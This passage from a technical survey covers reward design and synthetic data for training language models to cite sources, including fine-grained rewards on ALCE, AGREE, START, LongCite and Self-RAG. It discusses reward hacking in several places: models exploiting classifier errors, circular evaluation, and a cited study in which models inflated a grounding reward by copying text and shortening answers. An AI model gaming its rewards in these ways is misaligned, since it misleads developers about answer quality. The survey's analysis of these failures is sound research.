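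Combining several raters makes it harder for a model to exploit the mistakes of any one of them. Honovich and colleagues averaged the scores of three methods: their entailment model, another that compares texts sentence by sentence, and a system that turns the answer into questions and checks whether the source gives the same replies. The average reached an AUC of 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best single method. When the average was right but at least one method was wrong, only one was wrong in 85% of cases. A stricter design could require every rater to accept a sentence. If three raters each had the error rates in the example above, and their errors were independent, this design would accept fewer than 1% of unsupported sentences but also only 73% of supported ones. Their errors aren't independent, so the real protection would be weaker. The results from Honovich and colleagues also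 come from evaluating finished text, and a model in training might still find unsupported sentences that all three raters accept.

The most direct check is to have people grade a sample. This costs about $1 per judgement for short passages, based on the search-engine audit. If they grade 400 sentences from the model before training and 400 from after, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a 15-point gain but not a three-point one.

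An audit also reveals the rater's two error rates, and with those a developer can correct its score on much larger samples:

*p* = (score − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

With the example's numbers, a score of 62% gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%, the true figure. The correction only works if the audited sentences come from the trained model. With error rates measured before training, the 74% in the second row of the table would become 77%, although the true figure is still 60%.

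## Sentence-level rewards against one score per answer: LLaMA-2 trained on ALCE

WebGPT and GopherCite learned from one score per answer. If an answer has five good citations and one bad one, that score doesn't show which one is bad. In February 2024, Huang and colleagues tested scoring every sentence and every citation separately. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ALCE's three question sets. Some versions learned from the separate scores (*fine-grained rewards*), and others from the same scores added up into one number (a *holistic reward*).

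### Why the position of a reward matters

The idea comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), and two of these researchers also worked on the citation study. A language model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Working out which tokens earned the reward is known in reinforcement learning as the credit-assignment problem.

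Both papers use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come. Let V_t be its prediction just before token *t*, and r_t the reward placed on that token. The difference between what happened and what the value model expected is

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

PPO makes a token more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which adds up these differences from that token onward:

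A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a reward has a weight of 0.95^n for a token *n* places earlier. The weight is about 0.36 at 20 tokens and about 0.01 at 85 tokens, roughly the length of an ELI5 answer. If the whole reward comes at the last token, the first sentence gets nearly all its credit or blame through the value model, which would have to detect a bad citation by itself. Placing a reward directly on the citation means the value model doesn't have to do this.

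Wu and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from a task without citations, in which they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. One version received a single score for the whole text at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. These rewards add up to the single score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in where the reward is given. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence-level rewards.

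They also trained a question-answering model with separate rewards for relevance, factual errors and completeness. Annotators preferred its answers to those of a model trained on overall human preferences in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two models learned from different human judgements and also received rewards at different points in the answer. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating both kinds of reward from the same automatic scores.

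### Three rewards and where they go

With two worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-7B had a citation recall of only 14% on ASQA. Huang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT answer about 3,000 training questions and fine-tuned LLaMA on the results. This step, known as distillation, raised recall to 74.8%, so most of the improvement on ASQA came before any reward training.

They then used three rewards:

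- *Correctness:* +0.2 for each expected fact that the answer contains and −0.2 for each one it misses. (On QAMPARI, five correct items are enough to avoid any penalty.)
- *Citation recall:* +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages together support, and −0.2 for each other sentence.
- *Citation precision:* +0.2 for each citation that counts as relevant under ALCE's definition, and −0.2 for each other citation.

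For reinforcement learning, the correctness reward goes on the token that ends the answer, the recall reward on the last token of each sentence, and the precision reward on the closing bracket of each citation. The full reward for token *t* is

r_t = Σ_u Σ_k 1(t = T_k^u) · R_u^k − β log [P(a_t) / P_init(a_t)]

Here *u* indexes the three kinds of reward and *k* the pieces of text that each kind scores. R_u^k is the score of one piece and T_k^u is the position of its last token. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model before reinforcement learning, and penalises drift from that earlier model. β is set to 0.3.

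Suppose someone asks when, where and by whom a firm was founded, and the model writes three sentences:

1. The firm was founded in 1998 in Oslo, citing passages A and B.
2. It has 400 employees, citing C, which gives the number as 300.
3. Its head office is now in Bergen, citing D, which confirms this, and E, which is about another company.

| Token | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket of citation A | +0.2 | Only A gives the year |
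| Closing bracket of citation B | +0.2 | Only B gives the city |
| End of sentence 1 | +0.2 | A and B together support it |
| Closing bracket of citation C | −0.2 | The sentence has no support |
| End of sentence 2 | −0.2 | C gives a different number |
| Closing bracket of citation D | +0.2 | D supports the sentence alone |
| Closing bracket of citation E | −0.2 | E adds nothing |
| End of sentence 3 | +0.2 | The cited passages support it |
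| End of the answer | +0.2 | It gives the year and the city but not the founder |

The total is +0.6. The holistic reward gives all of it to the final token and 0 to every other token. If +0.6 is higher than the value model predicted, training can make the whole answer more likely, including the false sentence about employees.

### Choosing sentences instead of whole answers

Huang and colleagues also compared two forms of rejection sampling. In the holistic form, the model writes 16 complete answers to each training question, and the one with the highest total reward becomes a training example. In the fine-grained form, a beam search extends eight partial answers step by step. At each step, the model writes two possible next sentences for each partial answer, and the program scores the 16 extended answers and keeps the best eight. The search runs for at most five sentences on ASQA and ELI5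 and ten list items on QAMPARI. The two forms generate roughly the same amount of text.

Searching by sentence makes good answers much easier to find. Suppose each sentence has a 50% chance of being well cited. Then only one in 16 four-sentence answers will be well cited throughout, and a batch of 16 will contain at least one about 64% of the time. In the beam search, if all eight partial answers are well cited so far, at least one of the 16 extensions is practically certain to be well cited.

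This advantage comes from better search, though, not from better credit assignment. The beam search still ranks partial answers by a single total, and the model then learns to imitate every token of the top-ranked answer equally. Only the reinforcement learning runs test whether placing the rewards on particular tokens helps.

### The results

Each cell gives citation recall and precision on about 1,000 test questions:

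| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7 / 71.0 | 17.7 / 20.6 | 50.9 / 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B after distillation | 74.8 / 68.0 | 18.7 / 18.9 | 49.7 / 45.7 |
| + reinforcement learning, holistic | 75.8 / 70.1 | 16.4 / 18.9 | 51.8 / 49.3 |
| + reinforcement learning, fine-grained | 76.3 / 72.4 | 17.8 / 19.1 | 51.3 / 51.1 |
| + rejection sampling, holistic | 74.9 / 68.5 | 16.7 / 18.0 | 54.1 / 49.0 |
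| + rejection sampling, fine-grained | 76.7 / 74.4 | 18.6 / 19.5 | 58.8 / 55.0 |
| + both, holistic | 74.9 / 69.4 | 16.8 / 18.1 | 55.6 / 50.6 |
| + both, fine-grained | 77.8 / 76.3 | 19.5 / 20.0 | 60.9 / 60.2 |

Fine-grained training in both stages gave the best LLaMA results on all three datasets. Its lead over holistic training was largest on ELI5, at 5.2 points in recall (60.86 against 55.62) and 9.7 points in precision (60.23 against 50.58). The recall and precision leads were 3.0 and 7.0 points on ASQA, and 2.7 and 1.9 points on QAMPARI. On QAMPARI, however, the fine-grained model had improved by only about one point since distillation, while the holistic model had got slightly worse.

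Most of the lead of fine-grained rewards came from rejection sampling. With reinforcement learning alone, precision on ASQA and ELI5 was about two points higher with fine-grained rewards than with holistic ones, and recall on ELI5 was half a point lower. When Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, the two kinds of reinforcement learning differed by less than 1.3 points on every citation measure. Differences that small could easily be chance. Fine-grained reinforcement learning added more when it followed rejection sampling, raising precision on ELI5 by 5.2 points compared with 1.6 for the holistic version, although the two started from different models. The study is therefore good evidence for selecting answers sentence by sentence, but much weaker evidence for placing rewards on particular tokens.

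Rejection sampling used the TRUE classifier, which also scored the test, so part of its larger gain may come from the circularity described earlier. For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues switched to a smaller checker to save computing time, which made that comparison somewhat more independent.

### What happens without one of the rewards

Huang and colleagues repeated fine-grained rejection sampling with some of the rewards removed, training a separate model for each dataset. Without the two citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA was 49.5% instead of 77.7%, well below the 69.3% the model had reached after distillation. Its answers became longer and contained slightly more of the expected facts (41.3% instead of 40.2%). On ELI5, citation recall without these rewards was 41.1% instead of 61.3%.

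Removing the correctness reward had a smaller effect. Citation recall rose by almost two points on ASQA and ELI5, and the share of expected facts fell by less than one point. The drop was larger on QAMPARI, where the model found 12.6% of the expected items instead of 17.5%.

The correctness and citation rewards can conflict. On ELI5, the five retrieved passages contained only 9% of the expected claims, while ChatGPT's answers contained 13%, so ChatGPT must have supplied some of them from memory. A model that does the same gains correctness points for claims that no passage supports, but loses points for citing them badly. This may help explain why none of the LLaMA models trained with all three rewards covered more of the expected claims on ELI5 than the distilled model they started from.

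### Fewer sentences on ExpertQA

On ExpertQA's 2,169 specialist questions, fine-grained training raised the share of supported sentences but hardly changed FActScore. The number of sentences also changed. The last two columns below are estimates, calculated by multiplying the AutoAIS share by the number of sentences.

| Model | AutoAIS | FActScore | Sentences | Supported, approx. | Unsupported, approx. |
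|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 51.33 | 83.46 | 7,293 | 3,740 | 3,550 |
| Both stages, holistic | 59.42 | 83.71 | 8,012 | 4,760 | 3,250 |
| Both stages, fine-grained | 66.12 | 83.78 | 6,256 | 4,140 | 2,120 |

Fine-grained training cut the number of unsupported sentences by about 40% and raised the number of supported ones by about 10%. If the model had only left out 1,037 unsupported sentences, AutoAIS would have risen to about 60%, and that rise would have been more than half of the actual gain. The shorter answers don't seem to have lost useful content, since they covered 15.2% of the claims in the expert answers, compared with 15.3% before.

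Holistic training produced the most supported sentences, but also left far more unsupported ones. Its summed reward may explain its longer answers, because any extra sentence with one good citation adds 0.4 points. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that another reward based on counts of supported claims rose with the number of irrelevant claims. The fine-grained rewards used the same sums as the holistic reward, but their answers became shorter, and it is unclear why.

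### The remaining errors

The percentages from Huang and colleagues' check of 30 answers correspond to 19 citation errors. Twelve were the misreadings described earlier, six were redundant citations, and in one the model supposedly cited the wrong passage number. Ten of the misreadings each involved a single passage. For example, when asked which band the singer Michael Kiske belonged to, the model listed "Kiske", which the passage describes as the name of his solo album. In the other two, the model combined passages wrongly. According to one passage, 34 football players from Purdue University had received all-star recognition, and according to another, four were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The model wrote that the four were among the 34, which neither passage established.

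The checkers seem to have made a mistake in the wrong-number case. They marked the model down for citing passage 1 for the claim that Stanley Kubrick directed a film produced by Kirk Douglas, saying that only passage 2 mentions Kubrick. But passage 1, printed in full later in the paper, names Kubrick as the director Douglas worked with on two films. There are only 19 errors, so one such mistake changes the percentages noticeably.

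Huang and colleagues also noticed that the trained model's answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages. Some of the gain in citation scores may have come from copying, but they didn't measure how much text the model copied.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The study used a small model from 2023, and reinforcement learning has changed since then. Many later systems use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, compares each answer's reward with the group average, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this reinforces filler in a successful answer as strongly as the step that made it succeed. GRPO is therefore even closer to using one score per answer than PPO with a holistic reward, because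 PPO's value model can shift some credit between tokens.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest retest in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained four newer models to answer from passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages support. The models didn't have to say which passage supports which sentence, but the reward is otherwise close to citation recall. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B raised its reward on ASQA from 87.1 to 98.9 by shortening its answers from 74 words to 14 and copying 73% of the text, up from 39%. The share of expected short answers that it included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Huang and colleagues' correctness reward would probably have prevented such an extreme result, because it penalises missing facts.

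Pham and colleagues also tested a sentence-level reward modelled on those of Wu and Huang. In the median case, it lowered the error rate in sentences written in the model's own words. But in nearly every combination of model and dataset, the model also copied more, wrote less or wrote emptier sentences. Their own method also uses sentence-level rewards, but gives no reward for sentences that are mostly copied or that already follow from the question. In the median case, it reduced the error rate by 38% and increased the number of supported sentences in the model's own words by 46%, according to checkers not used in training. Both methods grade single sentences, so the difference between them comes mainly from which sentences they reward, and a sentence-level reward still teaches copying if it rewards copied sentences.

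*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from another form of detailed feedback. The model was taught to write an answer, label each bad citation as unsupported or irrelevant, and then correct the answer. Citation F1 on ASQA was 85.2 with labels for single citations and 81.1 when GPT-4 judged the first attempt as a whole. Training and testing used different classifiers, which makes the result less circular. However, the two versions also differed in the source of the feedback, so the four-point difference doesn't measure the effect of detail alone.

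Other results suggest that more detailed rewards are not always better. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models to make fewer false claims in answers without citations. One reward was the share of correct claims. The other was 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The all-or-nothing reward led to fewer false claims (45.8% against 51.7%) and lowered scores on a test of general helpfulness far less. Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a model gain points through changes of style that mislead the scorer. Both rewards give one score per answer, so the experiment doesn't test the placement of rewards within an answer, but it suggests that detailed scores can be harmful when the scorer is noisy.

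Detailed rewards can also require too much computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored the intermediate steps of mathematical solutions by having the model finish each partial solution several times. This method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of training updates, but was 14.3 points behind with the same number of generated tokens, because the extra attempts used 91% of them. This problem is much smaller for citations. Even a holistic citation score requires the classifier to check every sentence, so rewarding each sentence with its own result adds almost no computation. Only the beam search adds work, since it scores partial answers again at every step.

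It is also unclear how small the graded pieces should be. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that rewarding single tokens scored 44.5 on a set of health questions, compared with 32.2 for GRPO with one score per answer. But in *ProCredit* (2026), which trained models on multi-step tasks, rewarding each step as a whole beat spreading the same reward over its tokens by 8.3 points for a smaller model and 3.6 for a larger one. For citations, a sentence or a single claim is a natural unit because the classifier can't judge anything smaller. *DR Tulu* checks its reports claim by claim, but it averages the results into one number per report, so the reward no longer shows which claims had bad citations.

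## AGREE, START and LongCite: citation training data written by models

Most of LLaMA-2's improvement on ASQA came from imitating about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, before any reward training. Imitation needs a stronger model that already cites well, and the model being trained copies that model's mistakes too. Three projects from 2023 and 2024 made citation examples in different ways. In AGREE, a classifier added citations to answers the model had already written. In START, the model wrote documents to fit its own answers. For LongCite, a large model wrote questions, answers and citations for tens of thousands of long documents.

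### AGREE: a classifier adds the citations

In *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (2023), Ye, Sun and colleagues started with 4,500 questions and no answers. They took 2,500 from Natural Questions, 1,000 from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and 1,000 from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several facts to answer. They gave the base model, either Google's text-bison-001 or Llama-2-13B, each question with five retrieved passages, and it wrote four answers of a few sentences each. They didn't prompt it for citations at this stage.

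The TRUE classifier then compares every sentence with each of the five passages. If the best passage scores above 0.7, the program adds it as a citation. If no passage scores above 0.5, the sentence goes on a list of unsupported sentences. The program keeps the answer with the largest share of supported sentences, and the base model trains on that answer followed by the list.

One StrategyQA question asks whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could see the bald spot on Frankenstein's monster from above. The finished training example treats the four sentences of the answer as follows:

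| Sentence, shortened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Yes, Wadlow could see the bald spot from above | No citation, but not on the list either |
| The monster has a square bald head | Cites passage 1, about the monster |
| Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall | On the list of unsupported sentences |
| John Bloom, who played the monster, was 7 feet 4 inches tall | Cites passage 4, about Bloom |

The model supplied Wadlow's height from memory, and the list trains it to flag such claims. The first sentence has neither a citation nor a place on the list, so under the thresholds it must have scored between 0.5 and 0.7, yet none of the passages mentions Wadlow in the extracts that the paper prints. The score may be one of TRUE's mistakes, in which case the model learned from it.

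### Unsupported sentences as search queries

After training, the model writes the answer, the citations and the list by itself, without TRUE. Ye and colleagues use the list to direct further searches:

1. The model answers from the passages that the retriever found for the question.
2. The program keeps the passages that the answer cites.
3. It searches again, using the unsupported sentences as queries. If there are none, it uses the original question and looks for passages that the model hasn't seen.
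4. The model writes a new answer from the kept passages and the new ones.

The loop stops after four answers. For the Wadlow question, the sentence about his height would become a query. In one of the paper's examples, the model first stated without a citation that the largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska. The second search found a passage about a 1958 landslide there that caused a 524-metre wave, and the new answer cited that passage.

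The table gives citation recall. Natural Questions and StrategyQA also supplied training questions, while the other three datasets were new to the model. "Enterprise" contains customer-service questions that the model has to answer from a company's own documents.

| Model and method | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, prompted with examples | 42.8 | 20.6 | 38.2 | 10.2 | 30.6 |
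| AGREE, one answer | 50.5 | 25.5 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| AGREE, with further searches | 62.0 | 30.2 | 64.0 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| text-bison-001, prompted with examples | 52.1 | 13.6 | 47.3 | 22.7 | 30.2 |
| AGREE, one answer | 67.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| AGREE, with further searches | 70.1 | 39.2 | 73.2 | 62.9 | 57.2 |

Training raised recall on every dataset, including the new ones. It did little for the content of the answers. With Llama-2-13B and a single answer, accuracy changed by about two points or less on three datasets and fell from 21.0% to 17.1% on QAMPARI. Further searches raised accuracy by 3.1 points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on ASQA, but they also gave the model passages that the prompted version never saw. They are expensive too, at about 4,840 tokens per question compared with 1,210 for a single answer. (The prompted version uses 2,800, because its prompt has to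 include worked examples.)

The search loop may also be biased, because a query that states a claim tends to find pages that repeat it. This is a version of the cherry-picking that worried the WebGPT team. If the claim is false, the loop could end up finding a poor source that supports it.

### START: documents written to fit the answer

AGREE depends on what the retriever finds. START, introduced by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, removed this dependence by having Llama-2-13B answer a question from memory and then write the documents that support the answer. They made 5,000 examples this way. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who trained LLaMA-2 on ALCE.)

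Suppose the question is why bread goes stale.

1. The model writes an answer of up to five sentences, with no sources.
2. It splits the answer into claims. Here there are four: starch crystallises as the bread cools, moisture moves from the crumb to the crust, a refrigerator speeds up staling, and reheating partly reverses it.
3. The program groups the claims at random, perhaps starch with the refrigerator, and moisture with reheating.
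4. The model writes a document of about 100 words for each group, which we can call A and B. The program adds documents from other questions as distractors.
5. The program labels each claim in the original answer with the document that covers it. A sentence about both starch and moisture cites A and B.

The correct citations are known in advance because the model wrote each document to contain particular claims. Huang, Feng and colleagues checked the results with TRUE, which rated 92.3% of the statements as fully supported and 94.1% as free of irrelevant citations. The documents can still be false, since they repeat the model's factual errors. This probably does little harm to citation training, but it also means that the model never trains on a source that contradicts what it has already learned.

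The model first trains briefly on a fifth of these examples, which is the warm-up. Three rounds of self-training follow. In each round it writes several new answers to the synthetic questions, and an answer passes only if TRUE finds every statement supported and the answer covers at least 80% of the original claims. An answer about bread that leaves out the refrigerator covers 75% and fails. The program ranks the answers that pass by

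reward = coverage / [P(answer | relevant documents) / P(answer | all documents)]

The ratio in the denominator is 1 if the distractors don't change the model's probability of writing the answer, and higher if they reduce it. An answer with 90% coverage and a ratio of 1.2 scores 0.75, so it ranks below one with 80% coverage and a ratio of 1. Calculating this score requires a record of which documents are relevant, which building the data backwards also provides.

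The model then trains on the top-ranked answers, and on preference pairs that set them against weaker ones.

### What the warm-up changes

Self-training can only use answers that pass the filter. A model that cites badly writes few of them, so it has little to learn from and stays bad at citing. Huang, Feng and colleagues tested this by running the same three rounds without the warm-up:

| | Answers that pass, with / without warm-up | Citation F1 on ASQA, with / without | Expected short answers found on ASQA, with / without |
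|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 42.5% / 3.2% | 72.0 / 34.4 | 42.2% / 35.7% |
| Round 2 | 90.2% / 41.2% | 78.5 / 54.6 | 42.9% / 33.5% |
| Round 3 | 95.9% / 83.8% | 80.0 / 62.4 | 44.2% / 28.6% |

In the first round, about 425 of every 1,000 answers passed with the warm-up, compared with 32 without it. Without the warm-up, citation F1 still rose in every round but the content of the answers got worse, although the paper calls the problem stagnation. The content may have got worse because the few answers that passed at first were narrow or simple, and later rounds amplified their style.

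The warm-up alone doesn't teach the model to cite well. Right after the warm-up, citation F1 on ASQA was 23.5, lower than the 38.9 that Llama-2-13B gets from a prompt with two examples. Even ten passes through the synthetic data didn't match one round of self-training. A document written to state a claim is presumably much easier to cite than a real Wikipedia passage, so the synthetic examples may teach little beyond the format. But learning the format is enough for the model to produce usable answers for the first round of self-training.

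After three rounds, citation F1 was 80.0 on ASQA, 65.6 on ELI5 and 58.2 on StrategyQA, compared with 38.9, 16.5 and 25.4 for prompting. Most of the gain depended on the preference pairs. When trained only to imitate the passing answers, the model reached 57.0 on ASQA after three rounds.

On ELI5, the share of expected claims that appeared in the answers fell from 13.4% with prompting to 9.6% after training. ALCE's retrieved passages contain only about 9% of those claims, so the trained model may have stopped adding claims from memory rather than lost skill.

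### LongCite: from chunks down to sentences

AGREE and START work with short passages. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) wanted citations to single sentences in documents of up to 128,000 tokens, because a citation to a whole chapter is of little use. They used GLM-4, a large commercial model, to make the training data in four steps, which they call "coarse to fine".

For example, given a long government audit, GLM-4 might first write a question about why several projects are late, and then an eight-sentence answer. It writes the answer before any citations because asking for both at once made its answers worse.

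Next, the program cuts the audit into chunks of 128 tokens and retrieves the best matches for each sentence of the answer. It keeps about 40 chunks in total, which is five per sentence in this example. GLM-4 receives all of these chunks at once, divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each one. For example, it might cite chunk 41 for the statement that staff shortages caused delays.

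Chunk edges often cut through a sentence, so the program joins chunk 41 to chunks 40 and 42 and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 then picks the sentences that support the statement, say 6 to 8, or replies that none do. The program converts the sentence numbers into positions in the full audit.

Finally, the program discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, on the assumption that such an answer relies too much on GLM-4's memory. The 50,000 English and Chinese documents yielded 44,600 examples, which form the LongCite-45k dataset. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on this dataset and 76,000 general instruction examples.

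The filter counts citations without checking whether they are right. When the researchers ran the same steps on their test questions, without writing new questions or filtering, citation F1 was only 65.8, so the training data must contain many bad or missing citations. Surprisingly, both trained models scored higher. One explanation is that GLM-4 had to find evidence for an answer it had already written, whereas a trained model can limit its answer to statements it can cite.

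The form of the data also mattered. In another version, the program retrieved single sentences without going through chunks. Its citation F1 on the test questions was nearly as high as the standard version's (62.8), but a model trained on its data scored 50.1 on a set of 50 real user queries, against 63.6 for the standard version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the scattered sentence numbers, which they think are harder to learn than short ranges. Removing the filter lowered the score on the same queries much less, to 61.2.

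### Better citations and better answers

The main test has 1,000 questions on long documents, and GPT-4o scores both the citations and the answers. For each of the two LongCite models, the last column gives the score of a model trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed.

| Model | Citation F1 | Average length of a citation, in tokens | Answer score when citing | Answer score without citing |
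|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 100 | 52.1 | 60.2 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 | 71.7 | 67.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 27.2 | 96 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| LongCite-9B | 69.2 | 91 | 70.4 | 65.6 |

The prompted models all gave worse answers when they had to cite, but the LongCite models gave better answers than the versions trained without citations, by 7% and 9%. The 16% and 28% gains mentioned in the paper's text are for one dataset, summaries of government reports. Without that dataset, both leads shrink to about three points.

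Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand and gave two reasons for the improvement. Citing made the model look for evidence, so it made up less. When asked whether Duke Energy and another firm are both based in Massachusetts, the model trained without citations said the other firm's offices were Duke Energy's, while LongCite-9B cited the sentence that says Duke Energy has its headquarters in North Carolina. Citing also seemed to help the model keep track of which parts of a document it had covered, so its summaries drew on the middle and end as well as the beginning.

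These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is a handful of examples. In one of the summaries that the paper presents as better, LongCite-9B writes that 10 of 28 programmes were on track and "the remaining 14" were not, which makes only 24. The LongCite summaries are also longer, and a judge scoring for complete coverage might favour them for that. LongCite-9B's answers are only about as good as those of GLM-4-9B-chat without citations (70.4 against 70.8). For that model family, it is safer to conclude that training stopped citing from making answers worse.

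SelfCite, covered in a later section, takes LongCite-8B as its starting point.

### Self-RAG: support labels from GPT-4

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model to write labels instead of answers. GPT-4 labelled whether a passage fully, partly or not at all supported a piece of text. The researchers trained a Llama-2-7B critic on about 11,000 of these labels, along with others for relevance, usefulness and the need to search. The critic's support labels matched GPT-4's in 93.5% of test cases, and the researchers agreed with GPT-4 in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. They then used the critic to add passages and labels to 145,619 existing question-and-answer examples, and trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to produce both the text and the labels. When answering, the model drafts the next sentence from each of several passages in parallel and uses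 its own support labels to help choose which draft to keep. On ASQA, the smaller model had a citation precision of 66.9 and recall of 67.8, compared with 5.0 and 7.5 for the same base model trained on the same examples without labels or passages. Giving the support label more weight after training raised citation precision but made the text less fluent.

### Who wrote, filtered and tested the data

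| System | Training examples and their source | Base model | Rater that labelled or filtered | Rater in the main test | Citation score, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE | 4,500, by the base model | Llama-2-13B, text-bison-001 | TRUE | TRUE | Recall on ASQA 50.2, against 38.2 prompted (Llama, one answer) |
| START | 5,000, by the base model | Llama-2-13B | TRUE | TRUE | F1 on ASQA 80.0, against 38.9 prompted |
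| LongCite | 44,600, by GLM-4 | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B | None, only a count of cited statements | GPT-4o | F1 on long documents 72.0, against 19.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Self-RAG | 145,619, from existing datasets | Llama-2-7B and 13B | Critic trained on GPT-4's labels | TRUE | Precision on ASQA 66.9, against 5.0 without labels (7B) |

AGREE and START have the circularity problem described earlier, since both use TRUE to select training answers and to score the test. AGREE reports only automatic scores, but for START, Huang, Feng and colleagues also had two annotators grade 30 answers from each of five systems. The annotators found 76.2% of START's statements fully supported, compared with 68.5% for ChatGPT and 58.4% for a 13-billion-parameter version of the fine-grained reward model from the previous section. START's average recall across the three datasets, as measured by TRUE, was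 lower, at about 66%, so the human grades give no sign that START had learned to exploit the classifier. With only 30 answers per system, though, the lead over ChatGPT could be chance, and modest exploitation wouldn't show.

LongCite's test is less circular, because GPT-4o had no part in making the data. People also graded 150 answers from GLM-4 and the two LongCite models, and ranked the three models in the same order as GPT-4o did. TRUE put LongCite-9B ahead of LongCite-8B, and its precision judgements matched people's only 47.4% of the time, compared with 88.8% for GPT-4o. But the people followed the same scoring rules as GPT-4o, including full marks for statements that need no citation, so their grades don't resolve CiteEval's objection to those rules.

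It isn't clear how much it helps to have a stronger model write the training answers. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on answers written by text-bison-001 instead of its own, citation recall rose from 50.2 to 58.5 on ASQA and from 40.4 to 52.5 on QAMPARI, but fell slightly on the customer-service questions. Huang, Feng and colleagues had the much larger Llama-3-70B answer START's synthetic questions. A Llama-2-13B trained on those answers reached a citation F1 of 56.9 on ASQA, almost the same as START without its preference pairs and far below full START.

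Later work also suggests that better data has limits. *C²-Cite* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data from the same pipeline as SynSciQA, an earlier collection of synthetic cited answers, but changed the training method to take more account of the context around each citation. On average over three datasets, it beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison by 5.8% on citation quality and 17.4% on correctness. Because the data pipeline was the same, *C²-Cite* concludes that carefully built synthetic data alone is not sufficient. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed the new method, but it fits START's result that imitating good examples gave only part of the gain.

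### What the filters throw away

A filter that keeps only passing answers will lose hard questions. Suppose a program draws 16 answers per question. If 40% of the answers to an easy question pass, the training set will almost certainly include one of them. If 1% of the answers to a hard question pass, the chance is only about 15%. START's filter works this way, so without the warm-up its first training set must have been heavily tilted toward easy questions. AGREE keeps every question because it takes the best of four answers, however poor, and marks the unsupported sentences. LongCite has 5,400 fewer examples than documents (about 11%), and the missing ones may well include questions whose answers need more inference than quotation.

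AGREE has particular trouble with claims that combine several sources, because it compares each sentence with one passage at a time and attaches at most one citation. A sentence that needs two passages will therefore probably go on the unsupported list, even though ALCE's recall measure would accept it with both citations. The model thus learns to treat such sentences as unsupported, and none of its training examples has two citations on one sentence. This might be one reason for AGREE's low scores on StrategyQA, where answers often combine facts. START's random grouping produces sentences with two sources, and with Llama-2-13B it reached a citation F1 of 58.2 on StrategyQA, against 33.3 for AGREE, although only AGREE had trained on StrategyQA questions. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the number of citations.

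A preference for wording close to the source is harder to see. AGREE's prompt allows the model to reuse the words of the search results, and TRUE then picks the best-supported answer. Copied sentences are the easiest to support, so the chosen answers probably contain more copying than the rejected ones. The GRPO experiments by Pham and colleagues show how far a similar reward can push a model toward copying, but AGREE, START and LongCite don't report how much their models copy.

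All three also leave out justified refusals. If the passages don't contain the answer, the best reply is to say so, but no passage supports the sentence "the sources don't answer this question". TRUE would mark it as unsupported, START would discard it, and LongCite would drop it for having no citations. The problem rarely arises in START and LongCite, because their questions can be answered from the documents provided. Such data doesn't teach a model that the right passage might be missing. START's method could easily supply the missing examples by giving the model only the distractors, since a refusal would then be known in advance to be the correct reply.

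## APO, FRONT and Trust-Align: learning from preferred and rejected answers

Much of START's gain came from preference pairs. Three other systems from 2024 build such pairs for citations and train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close variant. They differ mainly in where the rejected answer comes from.

### Direct preference optimization

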